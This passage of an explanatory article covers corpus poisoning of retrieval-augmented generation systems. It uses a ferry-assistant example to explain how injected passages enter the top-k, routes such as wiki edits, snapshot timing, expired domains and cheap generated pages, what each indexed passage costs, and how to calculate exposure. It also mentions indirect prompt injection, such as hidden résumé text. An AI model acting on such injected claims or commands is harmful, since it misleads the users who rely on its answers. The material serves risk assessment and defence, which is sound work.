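# Corpus poisoning by volume and the odds that injected passages are retrieved

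## How retrieval selects passages and what an attacker can add

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model a few passages fetched from a searchable collection along with each question it has to answer. The collection may hold encyclopedia articles, news reports, a company's own documents or web pages. Developers adopted RAG because a language model alone is limited to its training data and sometimes produces made-up facts. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity among RAG's applications.

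Anyone who can write to the collection can influence the answers. Corpus poisoning means adding or altering passages to change what the system retrieves or answers. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) used this term for their attack in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, while Zou and colleagues call theirs knowledge corruption. In corpus poisoning by volume, the attacker relies on the number of added passages rather than fitting each one to a known question. The research literature has no established name for this approach, so "by volume" is only a description.

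### From a document to the model's context

Suppose a harbour town runs a question-answering assistant on its website. Before anyone asks a question, software collects the town's documents and splits them into passages, also called chunks, which the system later searches. Developers measure passages in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The default in OpenAI's *Vector Stores* reference is a maximum of 800 tokens per passage with an overlap of 400, so each passage repeats half of the one before it. At those settings, a document of 8,000 tokens becomes 19 passages, and most of its sentences appear in two of them. An assessor should therefore count the passages that outsiders add, not the documents, because one long wiki page can supply many passages.

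An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system stores the passages and their embeddings in a searchable index. When a resident asks a question, the system embeds the question too, scores every passage against it, and sends the k highest-scoring passages (the top-k) to the language model along with the question. The model then uses them to write the answer.

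In a toy index of six passages, each embedding has only two numbers. The first stands for how much a text concerns the ferry, and the second for how much it concerns winter. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and a person can seldom tell what any one of them means.) The question "When does the last ferry leave in winter?" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). A passage's score is the inner product of its embedding and the question's, which is the product of the first numbers plus the product of the second numbers. The winter ferry timetable has the embedding (0.7, 0.7), so it scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.98. With k = 3, the model receives the three highest-scoring passages.

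| Passage | Embedding | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter ferry timetable | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Notice on cancellations in icy weather | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.90 | 2 | 2 |
| Injected passage with a false departure time | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.84 | – | 3 |
| Summer ferry timetable | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.78 | 3 | 4 |
| Ferry fares | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.70 | 4 | 5 |
| Winter bus timetable | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.62 | 5 | 6 |
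| Museum opening hours | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.20 | 6 | 7 |

The injected passage scores 0.84 and displaces the summer timetable, which had held the last place with 0.78. That last-place score is the entry threshold for this question. An injected passage that scores above it always displaces the weakest of the clean top-k, even if the injected passage ranks first. Losing the summer timetable does no harm here, because it could not have answered the question. The harm comes from the false departure time, which the model now receives alongside the true one.

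When several injected passages are retrieved, they displace useful evidence. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, added five passages per question to SciFact, a test collection of 5,183 scientific documents. With a retriever that combined keyword and semantic ranking, the share of questions with at least one relevant document in the top ten fell from 66.3% to 54.7%. All 300 questions had an injected passage in the top ten, so for more than half of them the model would have received both relevant and injected passages.

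The same injected passage is not retrieved for a different question about the same ferry. "How often does the ferry run in July?" might have the embedding (0.9, 0.1). The three best clean passages are the summer timetable (0.82), the fares (0.73) and the winter timetable (0.70), and they all score higher than the injected passage (0.60). Whether a passage is retrieved depends on the question and on how much good clean material the index already holds for it.

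### Keyword ranking and embedding ranking

The standard keyword method is Best Matching 25, or BM25, which scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. For each question word the passage earns

IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / A)),

and the score is the sum over all the question's words. Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the length of the passage, A is the average length in the index, and k₁ and b are constants that the operator sets. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is a weight that grows as fewer passages contain the word, so a match on "ferry" earns far more than a match on "the". Repeating a word helps less and less, because the fraction levels off as f grows, and a long passage earns less than a short one for the same matches. A notice that speaks only of "the boat" earns nothing for the word "ferry".

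Embedding-based ranking, also called dense or semantic retrieval, can match texts that share no words. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide shows a search whose most relevant result contains none of the words in the query. This ability comes from training. In the type of system that Zhong and colleagues studied, one encoder handles questions and another handles passages. Developers typically train both on pairs of questions and matching passages, so that matching pairs get a high inner product and unrelated texts get a low one. An outsider's text can therefore rank well for a question whose wording the outsider never saw, provided the two are close enough in meaning.

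Production systems often combine keyword and semantic search and add further steps. OpenAI describes a file-search tool that rewrites the user's question, splits complex questions into several searches, and runs both kinds of search together. A reranker, which is a second, slower model, then reorders the results. By default the tool uses embeddings of 256 numbers and gives the language model up to 20 passages. An injected passage has to get through all of these stages. *PoisonedRAG* and most other early attack papers tested simpler pipelines, and *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that existing attacks become much less effective once a system splits documents into passages and reranks them. Top-k should therefore mean the set of passages that reaches the language model after any reranking.

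### What the attacker can and cannot do

Researchers broadly agree on what the attacker can do. Sung and colleagues assume the attacker can publish text that the system will index, but cannot change the question, the clean documents, the retriever or k. *RAGuard* (2026), which proposes a layered defence, likewise assumes the attacker can write to the collection through user-generated content, wiki edits or crawled web pages, but has no access to the model's weights, the users' questions or the prompt. Zou and colleagues also consider an insider who plants text in a company's private collection.

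The attacker's knowledge varies more from paper to paper. Zou and colleagues consider two settings. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, as happens when an operator uses a publicly released embedding model. In the black-box setting, the attacker can neither inspect nor query the retriever. The attacker knows the exact target questions in both settings.

Keyword search is an exception to the rule that the attacker cannot change the retriever, because adding many passages can change how it ranks text. BM25 takes its word weights and average passage length from the index. Sung and colleagues froze those statistics at their clean values to isolate the effect of the added documents, but a live index that recomputes them will shift as outsiders add text. For example, several thousand new passages about ferries make "ferry" a common word and lower its weight in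 every later search. This can change the rankings even among the clean passages, without any change to the software.

### A few fitted passages or many loose ones

An attacker who knows the question can write a passage to match it, most simply by including the question's own words. This directly improves the passage's keyword ranking and usually brings its embedding close to the question's as well. In the SciFact test with the combined retriever, one passage containing the full question was enough to enter the top ten for each of the 300 questions. Adding more passages in that situation doesn't increase the chance of entering the top ten, but it still pushes out clean evidence.

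Often the attacker knows only the topic. Residents may ask about the last boat, the evening crossing or getting home after a concert, and the attacker doesn't see these questions beforehand. A passage about winter crossings has a moderate chance of being retrieved for some wordings and almost none for others. Adding many slightly different passages gives the attacker many small chances across a range of questions. This requires no list of questions, no access to the retriever and no optimisation of individual texts.

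The attack of Zhong and colleagues falls between these two approaches. They optimised a small set of passages on sample questions and tested them on questions the attacker had not seen. The method needs access to the retriever's parameters, and the passages hardly worked on other retrievers. Most published experiments use fitted or optimised passages, so their success figures do not apply to loosely relevant text.

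### Training-data poisoning and prompt injection

Press reports often confuse corpus poisoning with two other attacks. One is the poisoning of training data, which changes the examples a model learns from and, through them, its weights. Corpus poisoning does not change the weights. An operator can end a bad passage's influence on later retrieval by deleting it from the index, but a model trained on the same page keeps what it learned until someone retrains or corrects it. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats control over training data and control over resources that a model takes in at run time as separate capabilities. An attacker can use the same web page for both attacks if crawlers collect it for a training set and for a search index.

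Prompt injection puts commands to the model into its input. An attacker can plant a passage that makes a false claim, such as a wrong ferry time, or one containing a command to recommend a certain taxi firm. The second is an indirect prompt injection because the command arrives through a document and not from the user. Both passages have to reach the top-k, so the same retrieval odds apply. Their effects after retrieval differ, and a filter that looks for commands will miss a false ferry time written in plain prose.

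Official catalogues draw the boundary between poisoning and prompt injection in different places. NIST classifies the poisoning of a RAG system's knowledge base as indirect prompt injection, because the attacker in both cases manipulates a resource that the model takes in. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* entry covers both false information and injected commands. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the security non-profit OWASP, uses the heading "Data Poisoning" for a scenario that is actually a prompt injection, in which a job applicant hides white-on-white text in a résumé telling the model to recommend the candidate. OWASP's newer list came out on August 4, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). It still has separate entries for prompt injection, for data and model poisoning, and for vector and embedding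 weaknesses, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports. The label in an incident report is therefore less informative than where the attacker's text was stored and whether it contained claims or commands.

The word "flooding" can also mislead, because *RAGuard* uses it for retrieval jamming, in which an attacker fills the collection with irrelevant documents to suppress the relevant ones. In poisoning by volume, the injected passages must be relevant enough to be retrieved, and the attacker usually wants to change an answer.

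### Exposure, attack success rate and poison fraction

Exposure is the share of questions for which at least one injected passage is in the top-k. In the ferry example, the injected passage is in the top-k for the winter question but not the July question, so exposure is 50%. Sung and colleagues distinguish two versions. Target exposure counts only passages written for the question being asked, while any-poison exposure counts every injected passage. In one test on NFCorpus, a collection of medical texts, they injected passages for all questions at once and measured target exposure of 80.5% and any-poison exposure of 96.6%. Any-poison exposure suits an assessment of volume, where no passage is written for a particular question.

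Attack success rate, as Zou and colleagues use the term, is the share of targeted questions that receive the attacker's answer. Zhong and colleagues use it for exposure, the share of questions with an adversarial passage in the top-k, and mostly report it for the top 20. A 90% attack success rate can therefore refer to wrong answers in one paper and only to retrieval in another. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) avoids the confusion by reporting retrieval separately, as Poison@k. Poison@k rose as k went from 2 to 5, so an exposure figure means little unless k is given.

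Even among papers that count answers, results depend on the scoring rule. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) added one poisoned passage per question and scored the same 100 answers generated without a defense in two ways. String matching found the attacker's answer in 60, but it also counts answers that mention the false claim in order to reject it. A language model judge classified 35 as endorsing the attacker's answer and another 9 as uncertain.

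Poison fraction is the share of passages in the index that were injected, which is one in seven, or about 14%, in the ferry example. It is the easiest of the three measures to calculate but the weakest guide to risk, because most of an index is irrelevant to any given question. The five passages that Sung and colleagues added for each SciFact question made up only 0.10% of the collection, yet they reached the top ten every time. Similarly, a thousand injected passages about one ferry would make up 0.01% of an index of ten million, but they could outnumber the clean passages about that ferry many times over.

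## Estimating how many passages an outsider can add, and at what cost

A thousand false passages about one ferry could do real damage to the harbour town's assistant, but only if someone could get them into the index. The number of passages an attacker can add, m, depends on which sources the town ingests and how much outside text reaches the index. It is usually much smaller than the number of pages the attacker publishes, because editors delete some pages, crawlers miss others, and filters discard more.

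### Listing the ways in

The list of sources should start from the software jobs that fill the index, since written policies often leave some sources out. Suppose the town's assistant reads council documents, Wikipedia articles about the region, a volunteer wiki on local history, crawled news and tourism sites, ferry reviews, support tickets, and files that residents upload with planning applications. Outsiders can add text to all of these except the council documents.

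| Route | Who can write | Review before indexing | How long bad text lasts | Cost of one more page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large public wiki | Almost anyone | Volunteers and software, mostly after publication | Hours if obvious, years if subtle | No fee, but reverts and blocks waste the work |
| Small wiki or copied wiki | Whoever its owner admits | Often little | Until the owner notices | Close to nothing |
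| Periodic snapshot | Anyone who could write to the source | Only the source's own | Until the next refresh, even if the source corrects it | Same as at the source |
| General web crawl | Anyone with a website, and commenters on other sites | Automatic filters | As long as the page stays online | A cent or two for the text, plus a share of the domain and hosting |
| User uploads | Applicants or account holders | File checks, seldom fact checks | Until someone deletes the file | An account and some time |
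| Tickets and reviews | Customers, or anyone with an email address | Spam filter, sometimes a moderator | Until someone deletes the item | An account and some time |

The last two rows describe common arrangements, not measurements. Published removal rates for uploads, tickets and reviews are scarce, so operators have to get them from their own logs. The useful figures are the largest number of items any outside account added in a month, the share that staff deleted, and the median time before deletion. These texts tend to be short. A 200-token ticket makes one passage, so 1,000 such tickets make 1,000 passages. If the system searches an upload only when answering the person who uploaded it, an attacker's uploads can't mislead anyone else.

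Ready-made datasets can contain passages written by outsiders without the operator realizing it. *Public MediaWiki Collection*, by nyuuzyou, contains 1,662,448 articles from 930 randomly selected public wikis. An operator who loads it relies on the moderation of 930 separate communities, some of which may have no active moderators.

### What moderation removes from a wiki

Wikipedia's editors quickly remove most of the bad text they notice. Earlier research reviewed in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025) found that editors identify many hoax articles soon after they appear. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) reports that, among newcomers' article edits that other editors reverted within 48 hours, the median time to the revert was 105 minutes. That figure excludes bad edits that stood for longer than two days, so it applies to obvious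 damage.

Plausible errors last far longer. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) found that citations of retracted papers took a median of 1,344 days, or about 3.7 years, to be corrected. The median ranged from 228 days in the physical sciences to 2,720 in the life sciences. These citations were presumably honest mistakes, but a false departure time in a well-written article resembles them more than vandalism. An assessor who uses the 105-minute figure for such text will underestimate m.

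Adding text to a wiki in bulk is technically easy, and some communities have welcomed it. According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of automated content on Wikipedia, software generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. One user generated over a million articles in the Egyptian Arabic edition. The practical limit is therefore how much editors tolerate and can check, which varies by wiki.

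English Wikipedia has made some machine-written articles easier to delete. Deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion, as heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains. In August 2025, editors agreed to let administrators skip this discussion for unreviewed machine-written articles that meet certain criteria, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. One criterion is leftover chatbot phrasing, which suggests that the submitter never read the text.

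Estimates of how much machine-written text Wikipedia holds depend on what researchers count. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, a 2024 analysis, detectors flagged over 5% of newly created English articles, at thresholds that would wrongly flag 1% of older ones. Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, estimated the influence of language models at about 1% in certain article categories. Neither number measures poisoning, since most people who use a language model to write an article don't intend an attack.

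A fork is a copy of a wiki under different management, without the editors who watched the original articles. In the Russian fork, content changed without the original community's governance. An index that includes a fork needs its own row in the list, with its own survival times.

### What a snapshot preserves

Wikipedia supplies its text for bulk reuse in snapshots, or dumps. A snapshot permanently keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied, including edits that are reverted minutes later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known estimate of the risk: an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. The paper is about training sets, not search indexes.

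They reached this number without editing anything. They searched 18 months of edit records, starting in January 2021, for reversions, which they identified by the wording of editors' comments, and measured how long each reverted edit had stood. They then estimated how predictable each article's copying time was. They counted a hypothetical edit as a success only if it was made before the article was copied and had not been reverted by then.

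The result is best read as the share of attempted edits that survive into the snapshot. At that rate, 1,000 well-timed edits to different articles would have left about 65 altered articles, and altering 6.5% of the encyclopedia would have required an attempt on every article. Carlini and colleagues expected rate limits and IP address bans to prevent anyone from attempting that many edits. Their estimate of the rate may still be low, because they allowed only one attempt per article and chose cautious bounds for the copying times. The same method gave rates from 0.95% to 25.3% for other language editions, with a median of 8.2%. Of the 35 editions they could analyse, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

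A snapshot matters for an index for a slightly different reason than for training. A bad passage is easy to delete from an index, but somebody has to know that it is bad, and a correction on the live site doesn't reach the copy by itself. If the harbour town refreshes its Wikipedia passages once a month, a false claim that stood on the site for two hours can stay in the assistant's index for up to a month. Residents keep receiving the claim during that time, while anyone who checks the live article finds nothing wrong.

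Wikimedia has since rebuilt much of this process. Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records a January 2026 decision to publish new exports, cut the schedule to once a month, and mark some of the older files as deprecated. The old file of current articles stays available. The new exports draw on a table of current revisions (Wikimedia Foundation, *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, 2025), and the *Wikimedia Downloads* page now recommends them over the old XML files.

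None of these pages describes the changes as a response to Carlini and colleagues, who had notified Wikimedia of the weakness. They had proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a while and applying later reversions before release. They estimated that lengthening the review window from five minutes to a day would let editors catch 90% of bad edits instead of 50%. The 6.5% figure applies to the older process, and a current figure would require new measurements. Under the monthly schedule, operators who rely on snapshots also wait longer for a bad passage to be replaced.

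The exports also include SHA-256 checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents (Wikimedia Foundation, *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*, 2025). A checksum shows that a download matches the published file, but it can't reveal a false edit that was already in an article when it was exported.

Operators who want fresher text can buy or request it from Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service. It streams every change as it happens, so a collection can follow corrections without a full rebuild. Its *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* describes a vandalism score for revisions, and Wikimedia Enterprise presents such signals as a way for customers to vet text as they ingest it. An index benefits only if its ingestion job reads the signals and processes deletions.

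### What a web crawl takes in

On the open web, the attacker can own the page, so no volunteer editor will revert it, and it lasts as long as someone pays for the site. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites that resemble news sites, used this method.

Buying an abandoned website is one way to acquire pages that a crawler already knows. Carlini and colleagues studied image datasets that list web addresses and leave each user to download the pictures. Some of the domain names in those addresses had expired and were for sale. In 2023, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the 408 million images in LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. That is roughly 0.15 cents per image. The price was low because one domain could host many listed images. Carlini and colleagues searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had done this and found none.

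Six of the datasets examined now publish SHA-256 hashes of their images, so a downloader can reject any file that has changed. This check also rejects images that changed for harmless reasons. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Text pages change even more often, so an index built by crawling them usually can't require an exact match. An operator who approves sites by name should check whether any of them has changed owner since approval.

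New pages are cheap to write. For *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) built a test set by having eight language models write new main text for pages on 1,172 websites, about 15 pages per site. A $300 budget for model access limited the number of sites. Each page cost between one and two cents, depending on whether the budget also covered a smaller set of pages that the models only polished. Some commercial website builders they considered would have charged $20 to $120 per site.

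Prices like these help explain why crawlers already encounter so much machine-written text. He and Govindan classified 20.9% of the websites they sampled from Common Crawl, a public web archive, between January and July 2026 as mostly machine-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) counted pages instead of sites and included text that a person wrote and a model edited. They estimated that about 24% of crawlable pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026, and that this share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

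Most of this growth came from sites that few others link to. Pages on the least connected domains accounted for 78.8% of the increase since the end of 2021 and made up 70.5% of the total in August 2026. Restricting a crawl to well-connected sites would reduce such text but not eliminate it, since 11.6% of pages in the most connected group also contained it. That group includes publishing platforms such as Wix, so a domain's connectedness is weak evidence of who wrote a particular page on it.

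Crawl filters remove a large share of pages, mainly for being short or badly formed. He and Govindan started with 50.3 million pages from recent Common Crawl archives. Only 32.0% had at least 200 tokens of English text, 27.1% also passed a set of quality rules, and 20.7% remained after the removal of pages that mostly repeated others on the same site. None of these rules tests whether a statement is true. The length rule removed most of the discarded pages, but a full page of ordinary prose would pass it, so 20.7% underestimates the survival rate of pages written to be read.

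An attacker can also add comments to other people's pages, but far fewer of those survive. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured this for training data in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They scanned 181,857 crawled pages and found a comment system on 3.4%. To avoid harming live sites, they replaced existing comments in archived copies with short test texts. Of these, 71.9% were still present after software had extracted the main text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for form, language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%.

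At these rates, 1,000 randomly chosen pages would include 34 with a comment system, 24 whose extracted text includes the comment, and about one whose comment reaches the final collection. Fewer than 34 would be open to anyone, because some comment systems require an account. The drop from 24 comments to about one comes from filters designed for training data. An index that takes extracted text without those filters would receive about 24 of the comments, each probably sharing a passage with text from the host page. Graf and colleagues also tested automated advertisements and found that their content doesn't appear in the extracted text.

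### From published pages to indexed passages

The index splits each surviving page into passages. For a page of L tokens, a passage length of c and an overlap of o, the number of passages is

n = (L − o) / (c − o), rounded up,

as long as the page is longer than one passage. Each new passage starts c − o tokens after the previous one. A 3,000-token page cut into 512-token passages with 64 tokens of overlap gives (3,000 − 64) / (512 − 64) = 2,936 / 448 = 6.55, which rounds up to 7. The seventh passage is shorter than the others, at 312 tokens. Software that splits at headings or paragraphs will give somewhat different counts, so it is worth running the real splitter on a few typical pages.

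Suppose an outsider publishes 1,000 such pages on a new website. If every page entered the index, m would be 7,000. The table gives estimates under three sets of assumptions. In the middle column, the crawl rate is a guess. The other two rates come from He and Govindan's counts, in which about 85% of the sufficiently long pages passed the quality rules and 76% of those remained after repeated text was removed. Those counts are for ordinary web pages, and injected pages may have higher or lower rates. All the rates in the low and high columns are assumptions.

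| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages published | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Crawled | 10%: 100 | 50%: 500 | 90%: 900 |
| Pass quality filters | 30%: 30 | 85%: 425 | 95%: 855 |
| Survive deduplication | 20%: 6 | 76%: 323 | 95%: 812 |
| Passages in the index (m), at 7 per page | 42 | 2,261 | 5,684 |

The low case might describe a site with no incoming links whose pages all follow one template. m is 135 times larger in the high column than in the low column, though the attacker did the same amount of writing. It makes sense to use all three values in later calculations and to replace the assumed rates with the operator's own as they become available. Crawl logs record how many pages of a newly discovered site the crawler fetches, and ingestion logs record how many each filter drops.

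These 2,261 passages won't all be about the same subject. A page about the ferry may have two passages on departure times and five on the harbour's history, and only the first two have much chance of being retrieved for a question about the last boat. For an estimate on one topic, m should include only the passages about that topic.

### Why the next passage is cheap, and what still costs money

With automatic ingestion, the operator doesn't have to approve each page. Once a crawler visits a site regularly, it fetches, splits and indexes new pages without further effort from the attacker. Most of the expense comes before the first page. If F is the fixed cost, g the cost of writing a page, N the number of pages, and m the total number of passages indexed, each indexed passage costs (F + g × N) / m on average.

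This estimate assumes that F, the cost of a domain and a year's hosting, is $100. It uses 1.7 cents for g, the cost of writing a page, though a 3,000-token page might cost more, depending on the model. In the middle case, the first 1,000 pages cost $117, or about 5 cents per indexed passage. Another 1,000 pages on the same site cost $17, or less than a cent per additional indexed passage. In the low case, only 42 passages from the first batch are indexed, so each costs $2.79. The price per indexed passage therefore depends much more on how many passages survive than on the cost of writing them.

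The attacker also has to spend money on whatever the operator makes scarce. If the index limits how many pages it takes from one domain, the attacker has to pay for more domains, and old domains with existing links are harder to find than new ones. On wikis and review sites, accounts in good standing are scarce because they take time to build up and a moderator can block them quickly. If a company accepts reviews only from people with a ferry ticket, the attacker has to buy a ticket for each review.

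The longer injected passages survive, the more of them accumulate. If an outsider adds r passages a day and each stays in the index for an average of T days, the index eventually holds about r × T of them. Suppose someone adds 50 a day to the local-history wiki and its editors remove each one after two and a half hours on average. An index that copies every change, including deletions, would hold about five at any time. If the ingestion job copies new text promptly but never processes deletions, the index would hold 1,500 after a month and more than 18,000 after a year, even though the editors have removed nearly all of them from the wiki.

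## Calculating the odds that one of many passages is retrieved

Perhaps two of the seven passages on each page of the outsider's new website concern departure times. For that topic, the low, middle and high estimates of m fall to 12, 646 and 1,624. To calculate the odds, an assessor also needs the single-passage rate, p, the chance that one injected passage scores above the entry threshold. The calculation takes one line if the passages' scores are independent and p is the same for every question. Real indexes meet neither condition, so assuming both can cause large errors.

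### The condition for entering the top-k

For one question, let C(1) be the highest score of any clean passage, C(2) the second highest, and so on. Let I(1), I(2) and so on be the injected scores in the same order. Statisticians call sorted values like these order statistics. Leaving ties aside, at least one injected passage enters the top-k exactly when

I(1) > C(k).

Whether any injected passage is retrieved depends only on the best injected score and C(k), the k-th highest clean score. If the best injected score is higher, at most k − 1 clean passages score above it, so that passage ranks k-th or better. Otherwise, k clean passages score higher and fill all k places.

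How many get in depends on a similar comparison. At least j injected passages enter the top-k exactly when

I(j) > C(k − j + 1).

When this holds, at most k − j clean passages and j − 1 injected ones score above the j-th best injected passage. That is at most k − 1 passages, so the j-th best injected passage is retrieved. When it fails, k − j + 1 clean passages and j − 1 injected ones score higher, and these k passages take all the places.

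In the ferry example, with k = 3, the best clean scores were 0.98, 0.90 and 0.78. Two injected passages are retrieved only if the second best of them scores above 0.90, and three only if the third best scores above 0.98. If the attacker adds passages that score 0.84, 0.83 and 0.80, all three beat the entry threshold of 0.78, but only the first reaches the model. Counting the injected passages above the threshold can therefore overstate how many the model receives.

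Retrieval research already uses order statistics. Yang (2026), in *AdaWidth*, studied how many of an embedding's numbers a search system needs to compare, and applied the same condition to a relevant document, which drops out of the top-k exactly when k others overtake it. *Efficiency Optimizations for Superblock-based Sparse Retrieval* (2026) uses the distribution of the i-th largest value to estimate which blocks of documents a search can safely skip. Both papers are about speed, but the condition is the same when some of the competing passages are malicious.

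### Exposure when passages are independent

The ranking is deterministic once the question, the index and the passages are fixed, so the uncertainty is about which passages the attacker will write. Robertson's *On Document Populations and Measures of IR Effectiveness* (2007) treats a collection as a sample from a much larger population of documents, so the scores for a topic are draws from a distribution. In these terms, p is the share of the injected passages' score distribution that lies above the entry threshold. Robertson warns that this view is suspect where a document's score depends on other documents, as it does when BM25 recomputes its word weights.

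Each injected passage misses the top-k with probability 1 − p. If the passages are independent, all m of them miss with probability (1 − p)^m, so the exposure for the question is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

With p = 0.001, exposure is 9.5% at m = 100, 63% at m = 1,000 and 95% at about m = 3,000. At m = 1,000, one passage beats the threshold on average, but sometimes two or three do, and 37% of the time none does. At the same p, the three estimates for the ferry website give exposures of 1.2%, 48% and 80%.

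To find the number of passages needed for an exposure E, the formula becomes

m = ln(1 − E) / ln(1 − p).

If each passage has a small chance p of being retrieved, the attacker needs about 0.7 / p passages for an even chance that at least one is retrieved, and about 3 / p for a 95% chance. If p is ten times smaller, the attacker needs ten times as many passages.

Even if the passages aren't independent, exposure can't exceed m × p, the expected number of injected passages above the threshold. Yang uses the same kind of bound because near-duplicates rule out sharper bounds that require independence. In the low case, with 12 passages and p = 0.001, exposure can't exceed 1.2%. At m = 1,000 with the same p, the bound is 100%, so it doesn't limit exposure.

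### How relevance trades against volume

The value of p depends on how far the injected passages' typical score lies below the threshold. In a simple model, their scores for a question follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and p is the area under the curve beyond the threshold.

| Threshold above the injected mean | p | Passages for 50% exposure | Passages for 95% exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
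| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 30 | 130 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 510 | 2,200 |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.0032% | 22,000 | 95,000 |

Suppose the injected passages about winter crossings have a mean score of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The threshold of 0.78 is then three standard deviations above the mean, and an attacker needs about 510 passages for an even chance that at least one is retrieved. If the mean were 0.62, the attacker would need 30. A small gain in relevance can thus replace a large gain in volume. Reducing the gap from 3 to 2.5 standard deviations cuts the number needed from 510 to about 110.

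The odds of retrieval are therefore more sensitive to errors in estimating relevance than to errors in estimating m. When the threshold is about three standard deviations away, misjudging that distance by 0.6 standard deviations changes the odds as much as misjudging m by a factor of ten.

The table also describes the best of m draws. The best of 30 passages has an even chance of reaching two standard deviations above the mean. The same chance of reaching three takes 510 passages, four takes 22,000, and five takes 2.4 million. Each further standard deviation multiplies the number of passages needed by a larger factor, first 17, then 43, then 110.

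The maximum grows this slowly because the height of the bell curve at z standard deviations is proportional to e^(−z²/2), which shrinks faster and faster as z increases. The best of m draws usually lies near the level that one draw in m exceeds. Solving for that level gives roughly √(2 ln m), where ln is the natural logarithm. *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes* (2025) gives a closer value for the centre:

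√(2 ln m) − ln √(4π ln m) / √(2 ln m).

This comes to 2.4 standard deviations for 100 passages, 3.1 for 1,000 and 4.8 for a million. Increasing the number of passages ten-thousandfold, from 100 to a million, only doubles the distance that the best one reaches.

Textbooks often approximate the distribution of the maximum by its limiting form, the Gumbel distribution. For normal scores, the approximation improves slowly as the number of draws grows, and *The Three Extreme Value Distributions* (2020) shows visible discrepancies at both 100 and 1,000 draws. With 100 passages and a threshold four standard deviations above the mean, the Gumbel form gives an exposure of 0.70%, while the exact formula gives 0.32%. The exact formula is also simpler, so there is little reason to use the approximation here.

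Getting a second injected passage retrieved can be much harder than getting the first. In the toy index, the second-best injected passage must score above 0.90, which is 4.5 standard deviations above the injected passages' mean. A thousand passages have a 74% chance of placing one in the top three, but only about a six-in-a-million chance of placing two. A large index usually has many clean passages with similar scores around rank k, so taking the next place is easier there than in this example.

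### When score tails are not normal

The figures for distant thresholds depend heavily on the shape of the curve's upper tail, which need not be normal for real scores. Arampatzis and Robertson (2010), in *Modeling score distributions in information retrieval*, review decades of attempts to describe how retrieval scores are distributed. The most popular model combines a normal distribution for relevant documents with an exponential one for the rest. They consider it a usable approximation, although their theoretical argument favours a pair of gamma distributions, which can be lopsided.

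The evidence for any one shape of score distribution is mixed. The exponential curve generally fits the highest scores of irrelevant documents but not their whole range. The theoretical argument that relevant documents have normally distributed scores is strongest for long queries, but residents tend to ask short questions. When Arampatzis and Robertson fitted the normal-exponential model to 110 sets of search results from a 2004 evaluation, it described some well and failed completely on others. An attacker's loosely relevant passages could resemble either the relevant or the irrelevant documents.

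Volume helps far more with an exponential tail. *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem* (2019) shows that the maximum of m exponential draws is most likely to be ln m, so raising it by one standard deviation always takes about 2.7 times as many draws.

| Threshold above the injected mean | Passages for 50% exposure, normal scores | Passages for 50% exposure, exponential scores |
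|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 30 | 14 |
| 3 standard deviations | 510 | 37 |
| 4 standard deviations | 22,000 | 100 |

At four standard deviations, the two models differ by a factor of more than 200, even though they have the same mean and standard deviation. Scores can also have an upper limit. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare embeddings, never exceeds 1, and the passages an attacker can write may all score well below that. If none of them can reach the threshold, p is zero and adding more passages won't help. The normal model helps explain how relevance and volume trade off, but an estimate for a real index should come from counting how often test passages exceed the threshold.

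### Near-duplicates

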